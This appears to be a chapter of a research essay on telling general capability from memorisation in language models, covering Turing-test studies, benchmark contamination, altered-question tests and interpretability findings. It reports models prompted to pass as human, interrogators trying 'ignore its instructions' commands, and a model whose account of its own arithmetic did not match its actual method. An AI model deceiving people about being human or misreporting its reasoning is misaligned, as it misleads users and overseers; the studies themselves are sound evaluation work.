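Later researchers often used an easier version with a single witness, who was either a person or a machine. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the original version, with one witness of each kind. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to act as interrogators or human witnesses. The interrogator talked to both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes. They delayed the machines' replies to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type.

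Jones and Bergen prompted all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them recent news and details of the study. In some games, the prompt for GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 also described a character to play, a quiet 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture, used some slang, mostly answered in fewer than five words and knew little about the world. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included the older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

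| Witness | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the machine as the human half the time. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not simply guessing and could usually tell a person from a crude program. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50% in both groups. Without it, GPT-4.5 and Llama scored significantly below 50% among the students, but not among the Prolific participants.

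Jones and Bergen conclude that both models pass when given the persona prompt, which is a fair reading of the standard test. Even without the prompt, GPT-4.5 would have met the 30% mark that Turing predicted. But ELIZA came within three points of that mark among the Prolific participants, which is a good reason not to treat 30% as a threshold for intelligence.

The test did not work as Turing had imagined. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They more often explained their choices by style, such as a typo, than by the quality of an answer. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI. When interrogators judged a witness to be human because it lacked knowledge, they tended to be right.

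The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score, apparently in part by making the model seem less able. It instructed the model to write briefly, leave out full stops and not pretend to know much. Such instructions can raise the score on a test of resemblance to a person, because knowing too much reveals that the model is a machine, though they should lower the score on a test of intelligence. Jones and Bergen likewise describe the Turing test as fundamentally a test of humanlikeness.

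They also argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. It did need to hold a coherent conversation, which ELIZA could not. But a perfect copy of a person would win only half its games on average. A machine that wins 73% fits the interrogators' idea of a person better than actual people do, and an appealing style may be enough to explain the difference. The result does support Chen and colleagues' modest use of it as evidence of literacy and adequate conversation.

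The result may also depend on who asks the questions. Students did better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask a supposed fellow student about classes or places to eat on campus. Few interrogators said something strange or tried commands such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions, but those who did were the most accurate. Experts with an hour and money at stake might do much better.

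### Whose score it is

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games under one prompt and 36% under another, with the same parameters. Each win rate therefore describes the model playing a particular character under a particular prompt. Jones and Bergen think it makes no real difference whether the credit for passing belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, since developers could train the same behavior into the model. That is reasonable for deciding whether a system can pass, but an examiner who wants to find a model's limits still has to know whether another prompt would have changed the result.

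A chatbot can give a wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge or because it is playing a character who lacks it. Marks and colleagues compare this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may be mistaken, or may have knowingly written a character who is. They also imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to have Alice lie, or it might switch to Bob when asked about them. Bob's answers would be sincere, but an examiner could not use them to determine what the model had learned.

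Right answers are less ambiguous than wrong ones. A model can play a character who knows less than it does, but the character can't factor a number if the model has no way to find the factors. Shanahan and colleagues write more generally that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of its characters' capacities. A high score on a sound test therefore shows an ability the model has, but a low score is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems.

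Companies train the Assistant, the chatbot's default character, to be knowledgeable and helpful, and reward it for correct answers, so it should not normally hide much of what the model can do on an ordinary exam. Jones and Bergen found that a persona greatly affected how human a model seemed, but the effect on a mathematics test could be far smaller. Someone who blames a poor result on the character should be able to name another prompt that makes the same model do better.

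Choosing the prompt with the best score can overstate a model's ability, because that score may be partly due to chance. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% under every prompt, and an examiner tries twenty prompts on a test of 100 questions. If chance affects each result independently, the best of the twenty scores will average about 69%, nine points too high. Jones and Bergen avoided this problem by comparing five prompts in an exploratory study and then testing the best one in new games with new participants. Examiners can do the same by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

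The default prompt is still the right one for some purposes. An employer who plans to use the ordinary assistant needs to know how that assistant performs, even if another character could do better. A regulator who wants to know what other people could do with the model should look for the prompt that produces its best performance.

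## Tests that separate general capability from pattern reproduction

Even with the right prompt, an examiner can't tell from a correct answer whether the model worked it out or matched the question to something in its training data.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses only by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. It repeats this each time the interrogator types, choosing only from conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine, often called Blockhead, would pass an hour-long Turing test. Block says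 it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list.

Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play. Block concludes that two systems could respond identically to every possible question even though only one was intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence.

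If Block is right, no set of questions can settle the matter in principle, because the list already contains a reply to each of them. Like Maudlin's look-up table, the list is too large to exist, but Block likewise considers size irrelevant to a conceptual argument. He also suggests a smaller machine, which is a more realistic worry. It would combine a modest store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, and it might do as well as most people, because people get bored, misread questions and ramble.

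An examiner can rule out memorization by choosing a task with too many possible answers to store. A table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers needs 810,000 entries, which would fit on a phone. For ten-digit numbers, it would need about 8 × 10^19, far more than any computer could hold. A system that can multiply randomly chosen ten-digit numbers must therefore be using some method, even if nobody has inspected it.

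*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words from its training data, guided by how likely the words are to occur together but not by what they mean. On this account, readers supply the meaning. This was a useful warning against trusting fluent text, but it doesn't predict which tasks a model will fail, because "stitching together" could describe anything from copying a sentence to combining a dozen learned rules. Combining rules can solve problems that no one has written down.

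People also rely on familiar patterns. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote a news story that gave unicorns a "distinctive horn" and, in the next sentence, four horns. A reader who was skimming could easily miss the contradiction. The economist Robin Hanson has said that his typical student mostly learns which words go together, and answers wrongly when an exam question departs from the usual associations. Few people would conclude that such students have no general intelligence.

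Pattern reproduction is a matter of degree. A stored answer is useless once the question changes, a rule of thumb still works after some changes, and a correct method works for every problem of its kind. An examiner can estimate where a model falls in this range by changing a task and measuring how much the model's score drops.

### Fresh questions

The simplest change is to replace the questions with new ones of the same kind. Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the items on an old test and always gets those right. It answers the rest correctly at a rate *g*, its true ability. Its expected score on the old test is

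*m* + (1 − *m*)*g*.

A model can't have memorised fresh items, so its expected score on them is *g*, the share it can solve without memorisation. If it scores 90% on the old test and 75% on the fresh one, then the share of old items it memorised is *m* = (0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or 60%. Memorising those items raised its score by only 15 points because it would have solved three quarters of them anyway.

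This calculation assumes that the fresh items are as hard as the old ones, that the memorised items are as hard as the rest, and that the model either remembers an answer completely or gets no help from memory. The result is sensitive to the first assumption. If the fresh items were harder, and the model could solve 85% of the old ones without memorisation, the memorised share would be only a third. The 15-point gap is also subject to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25 points if each test has 100 items.

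A model that does as well on new questions as on old ones probably didn't need to memorise the old ones, though it may have trained on thousands of similar questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, could make a similar comparison with its hardest set of mathematics problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI could not see (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%). There is no sign that access helped, though the numbers are small.

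The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is less reassuring. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 public Python projects. A model gets the code from before the issue was resolved and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The original solution, called the gold patch, is public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the task description didn't mention, and others checked for functionality it didn't request. About 82 tasks were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark, while an earlier estimate given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* put the error rate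 at 5–10%. If none of the 82 could be passed honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, not far above the best model's 80.9% at the time of the audit.

Flaws like these give memorization an advantage, because a model that remembers the original fix can satisfy an unstated requirement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests expected a particular new setting, and the model's reasoning included roughly which later version of the software introduced it. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about six points to the model's score.

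OpenAI also had GPT-5 prompt three models for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced parts of some task descriptions or gold patches. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected code with its exact line numbers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of contamination. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

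A model hasn't necessarily memorised a software repair just because the repair is public. *Inquest* (2026), a study of locating software faults, asked a model which files had been changed to fix 1,000 publicly reported bugs. Given only the report's number, the model got none right. Given the title as well, it claimed to remember 2.1% of the repairs and got 1.6% right. Persistent questioning like OpenAI's might have recovered more, but the result is a reason to test for memorisation instead of assuming it.

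Passing the tests honestly doesn't guarantee a good repair either. METR paid four maintainers of three of the projects to review changes that had passed, and reported that the maintainers would not accept many of them. Fresh tasks can't fix this problem because it comes from what the tests measure.

### Changed questions

An examiner can alter existing questions instead of writing new ones. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the logic behind two kinds of change. The first is a small edit that changes the correct answer. A model that reasons will adapt, while one that relies on memory will tend to repeat the old answer. The second is a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. The reasoning model should still succeed, but the model that relies on memory may no longer recognise the question.

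*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on familiar tasks with changed rules. One task was addition in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 48 is 84 rather than 83. GPT-4 was almost perfect at ordinary two-digit addition but much worse in base 9. Another task asked whether chess openings were legal if knights and bishops swapped starting positions. The tests included simple questions to check that the models had understood the new rules. Across the tasks, the models often did better than chance under the new rules but consistently worse than under the usual ones. They had learned something more general than a list of answers, but it depended heavily on the usual rules.

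In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, and varied only how likely the hidden message was as a sequence of words. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the message was likely and 13% of the time when it was unlikely. The decoding procedure is the same in both cases, so a system that only followed it would do equally well on both. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to training on next-word prediction. In a 2024 follow-up, they found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better but was still more accurate when the answer was likely text.

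In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Changing the numbers generally lowered scores more than changing the names, although the strongest models lost very little from either. Adding irrelevant clauses had a larger effect, lowering scores by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and the altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Some models subtracted these five, although the answer is still 190.

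That result is harder to interpret than the effect of changing the numbers. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a pupil might guess that the teacher wanted the small kiwis left out. A model that subtracts them may be following the same convention rather than failing at arithmetic. Following the convention is still a kind of pattern matching, but people might do it too.

All these models are now old. More recently, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if the original mentioned 14 casualties, 9 injured and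 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions when the article was fictitious. The largest reported drop, 15.7%, was for a small model on one type of question. The models rarely gave the answer that was true of the real topic, so they were mostly not replacing reasoning with a remembered fact. Some also did worse on questions that required only finding a stated fact in the text. For the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, the drop was 7.0% on both kinds of question. Familiar names may therefore make a text easier to follow, whether or not the question requires reasoning.

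Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, applied the method to SWE-bench Verified. They disguised the code without changing what it did, and they reworded the task descriptions. They reordered definitions, rewrote the lines near the bug, and renamed files and functions, so that a name such as "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". For the four models they tested, including GPT-5.1, the success rate fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered it more than any other single change. The models also took more actions, and over 80% of the extra ones went into exploring the code.

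To check whether disguised code was simply harder to work with, the team disguised tasks that had appeared only after the models' release. The models again needed more effort, but their success rate did not fall. This suggests that most of the lost success on the older tasks had depended on familiarity.

The team also tested what the models could recall before being shown any code. Each model showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled details of the actual repair or its tests. The formula for memorised items shows how contamination can be this widespread and still explain only a small part of a score. If a model fully remembered 18% of the tasks and could solve an assumed 60% of the rest without memory, it would score about 67%, and disguising the code would lower its score by about seven points.

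If a model still solves a problem after the examiner changes a feature of it, the model's success didn't depend on that feature. To interpret a failure, the examiner needs a control like the one with recent tasks, because many changes make a problem longer, stranger or more ambiguous as well as less familiar.

### Larger puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used puzzles that an examiner can make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. A memorised solution for three discs won't solve ten, but a short method works for any number. The player moves all but the largest disc to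 the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack.

The Apple researchers compared models that write out long reasoning before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with similar models that don't. The ordinary models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Models still failed on the large puzzles when the prompt included the method for solving them. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

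Alexander Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with the help of Claude Opus. He pointed out that the models had to list every move and could run out of space. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, yet the Apple team marked the models as failing them. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, the models did well. He later described the reply as a joke and acknowledged mistakes in it, but he was right about the unsolvable puzzles.

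The space limit explains less, because the models were already failing with about eight to ten discs. If each move takes about ten tokens, 12 discs require roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 discs 82,000, so only the solutions for 13 or more discs would exceed the limit of 64,000. Occasional slips could also cause the failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight discs, 36% with ten and almost never with 15. Accuracy can therefore collapse sharply even if the model knows the method and is equally reliable at every step.

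*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated some of the tests. Models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, even when allowed to work in stages. The original experiment is therefore fair evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure by writing out every step, but weak evidence that they lacked the method, since they could write it as a program.

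Whether the program should count depends on what the test is meant to measure. It avoids the task if the test is of patient execution, but if the test is of whether a model has grasped the general solution, the program is better evidence than the list of moves, because one program covers every number of discs. Later models are probably much more reliable over long procedures, judging by their time horizons on METR's software tasks.

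### Problems with no known answer

The most direct way to rule out a memorised answer is to ask a question that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, chose conjectures that seemed difficult and would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them.

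The first problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Starting at 1 and doubling gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest is 2^(*n*−1). Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how AI models did when asked to prove or disprove 68 mathematical conjectures. Because there was no answer key, the models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of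 the 68 conjectures (3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different settings. Across all of its attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once, including the one from 1931, which it disproved:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
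| 1 | Sets whose selections have different totals | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite networks that are almost two-colorable | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Branching patterns in dense networks | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

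These extra attempts don't count towards the benchmark score. The original run cost about $20,000, and the extra attempts brought the total to over $220,000. Another 172 attempts across 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Astra's success evidently depended much more on the problem than on luck.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. These solutions may enter later models' training data. Epoch AI can then exclude every conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and compare models on the rest, but the comparison will become less precise as fewer conjectures remain.

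Astra can't have memorised proofs that didn't exist, but it could have combined known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to judge how new an idea is. On a first look, they found that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also used three. This makes it unlikely that Astra was adapting a single stored argument. Much of human research also consists of recombining known ideas, and a combination that solves an important problem is a real result.

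Failure on these problems is much less informative. Most mathematicians would also score zero, as would nearly everyone else. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. An earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

Solving open math problems is also a narrow test. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes earlier AI solutions to open problems as an existence proof, because they show that AI can make significant contributions to mathematics. They don't show how often it can, or whether it could do the same in history or medicine, where no program can check the result. Astra's solutions are strong evidence that recall doesn't explain its mathematical ability, but little evidence that it is capable in other fields.

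### What the same changes do to people

People also do worse on problems without familiar content. In a task the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, a person sees four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7 and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone.

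In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students two versions of a card puzzle with the same logic. In one, four cards each showed a person's drink on one side and age on the other, and students had to choose which cards to check to test the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. About three quarters correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while hardly any solved the abstract version. By the standard some critics apply to language models, these students were reproducing a familiar pattern rather than reasoning.

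Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) compared people and language models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*. Both were more accurate when a problem's content supported the logically correct answer, and less accurate when the content was unfamiliar or contradicted common beliefs. A lower score after a problem's content is changed is therefore not enough to distinguish a model from a person. The examiner also needs to know how far people's scores fall after the same change, and whether those scores recover when people have more time, paper to work on or a chance to recheck their answers.

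A person who fails the card task can usually follow an explanation and then solve new versions. A fair test would give a model the same opportunity, which is one reason to value tests such as ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to learn the rules as it goes. The table lists five criteria for judging how general an ability is. Since a model can meet one and fail another, an examiner should use several and check each failure for other possible causes.

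| Criterion | How to test it | What success rules out | Other possible causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance to wording | Paraphrase the question or change its names | Dependence on the exact text | The new wording is unclear |
| Transfer to new rules | Change a rule, such as the number base | Dependence on the usual version of the task | The model misunderstood the rule, or the new version takes more steps |
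| Growth with problem size | Enlarge the problem but keep its rules | Stored solutions to small cases | Output limits, accumulated slips or a problem with no solution |
| Learning during the test | Make the model discover unfamiliar rules | Complete reliance on skills it already had | The format hides information, or the harness discards what the model learned |
| New results | Pose a problem that nobody has solved | Recall of the answer | The problem is too hard for almost anyone, or the proof is too costly to formalise |

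## Evidence from inside the models

An examiner can test a system only on the variations they think of. One system might look up sums in a table that covers the numbers from 0 to 99, while another adds digit by digit. Both could add any two numbers in that range, but only the second could add 364 and 218. Someone who could see how each system got its answers would know this without testing larger numbers.

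Researchers can inspect a language model far more thoroughly than a person's brain. A model processes text in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Researchers call these numbers activations, and the units that produce them neurons. Anyone who has the model's parameters can record the activations, change some of them and see how the answer changes. Working out what the activations represent is hard, so most of the evidence comes from small models or simple tasks.

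### A network that learned to calculate

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that went from memorizing answers to calculating them. Its task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as a system that had memorized its training pairs would. After about 10,000 passes through the same pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%, a kind of late improvement that researchers call grokking.

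The team then worked out the method the network had learned. It resembles adding times on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. To add 5 hours to 9 o'clock, turn the hand from 270 degrees by another 150. That makes 420 degrees, or one full turn and 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The network does this in three steps:

1. It turns each number into an angle, which it stores as a sine and a cosine.
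2. It calculates the sine and cosine of the two angles' sum, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. For each possible answer, it calculates the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the sum. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the two match.

The network adds up five cosines, which make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns over the 113 numbers. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbors score about −2. With only one cosine that made a single turn, the right answer would score 1, almost tied with its neighbors at 0.998.

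Performance fell to chance when the team removed these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. They also found that the general method had developed gradually while the network was still relying on memorized answers. The sudden improvement came later, as a penalty on large parameters cleared away the memorized answers. For a time, then, the network scored low on new pairs even though it had already learned a general method.

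*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in an image-generating model that did modular addition with pictures, so the method isn't limited to one kind of network. Both experiments show that training can replace memorization with a general procedure. They are weak evidence about large language models, which learn many tasks and seldom train on the same data thousands of times.

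### A board that the model never saw

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model trained only to continue sequences would come to represent whatever produced them. The sequences came from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and capture the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The model trained on 20 million games, each written as a list of squares, and was given neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

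Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorization, the team trained another model without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That model still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time in games it could not have seen.

The team then trained a small second network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's activations. At best it got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained model. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The team therefore altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Altering the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just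 as well for positions that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in training.

Later work supported this result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model represents discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they too learn the layout of the board.

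However, a model can use the board to choose moves without using it to learn other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave trained Othello models a little data from new tasks whose answers depended only on the position. A model that relied on the board would give the same answer for two different lists of moves that led to the same position. A transformer (the design behind most language models) trained to predict Othello moves did this 70% of the time, compared with 71% for one without that training. When the team trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The models seemed to keep only as much of the position as they needed to predict the next move.

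The same team trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best described its predictions. The formula was nonsense, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. A comparison model that received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law of gravity.

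A model can predict the rest of an orbit without having learned about forces, just as Kepler described the planets' orbits before Newton explained them. This result is a good reason not to infer deeper knowledge from a near-perfect score on one task. But the model tested was small and had trained only on orbits, whereas large language models have also trained on physics textbooks.

For newer models, some of the evidence comes from what they write. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote explicit models of games and other situations. Of 134 game models that passed the basic checks, 28 matched the reference exactly, and the rest differed mostly by including extra structure. These mismatches are weak evidence that the language models failed to understand the games, because some games can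 reasonably be modeled in more than one way. The test also doesn't show what the language models represent internally.

### How language models add

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute for part of the model from 30 million units called features, which often correspond to a single recognizable idea. They followed how the features affected one another, then checked the main links by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

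"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in two ways at once. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorized rule that a 6 and a 9 make a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

When the team asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. An examiner therefore can't rely on a model's own account of how it reached an answer.

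The model has memorized the rule for 6 and 9, but it applies the rule well beyond sums. The same feature was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and when it worked out the year of a journal article from the volume number. When the team replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses one mechanism in very different texts instead of storing a separate answer for each.

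Claude 3.5 Haiku can also combine recall and reasoning. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it identified Texas and then Austin, while a direct association between Dallas and Austin contributed to the answer. When Anthropic replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. Anthropic reports that some features work across languages, and that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

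The researchers chose these examples from their successes. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered a small part of what the model was doing.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic more systematically in four open models, including two sizes of Llama 3. To find out which neurons mattered for a problem such as 226 − 68, they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get most answers right. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and made answers that fitted the pattern slightly more likely.

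A few such rules can identify an answer. Suppose one favors results between 150 and 180, another numbers ending in 8, and a third numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums. When they switched off the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It did not fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

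Such a collection differs from an algorithm partly in its precision. If the three kinds of rule in the example were exact and no range covered more than 30 numbers, the rules would identify any result correctly. The real rules were less reliable. The smaller Llama model had more relevant neurons on problems it got wrong than on those it got right, but on the problems it got wrong, those neurons together gave the right answer slightly less support.

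In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a more unified method. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating it, much as the network with the 113-hour clock adds angles. The two accounts may partly describe the same computation, because a helix that turns once every ten numbers would track the last digit. Transformers can also learn to add exactly. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained one to add whole numbers and verified its complete method, including rare cases.

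### Tracing answers to training documents

Another approach is to find out which documents taught the model to give an answer. Removing a document and training the model again would show whether the answer became less likely, but repeating this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead estimated the effect mathematically. They took 5 million documents from the pretraining data of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked the documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved simple arithmetic, slopes of lines or linear equations.

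For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. Missing answers in the sample don't fully explain the low reasoning figures, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found results of intermediate steps in documents that had little influence.

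A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to others in a similar way, even though the numbers were different. Many of the most influential documents showed how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code. One would expect this if the models had learned a procedure from many examples instead of retrieving a stored solution.

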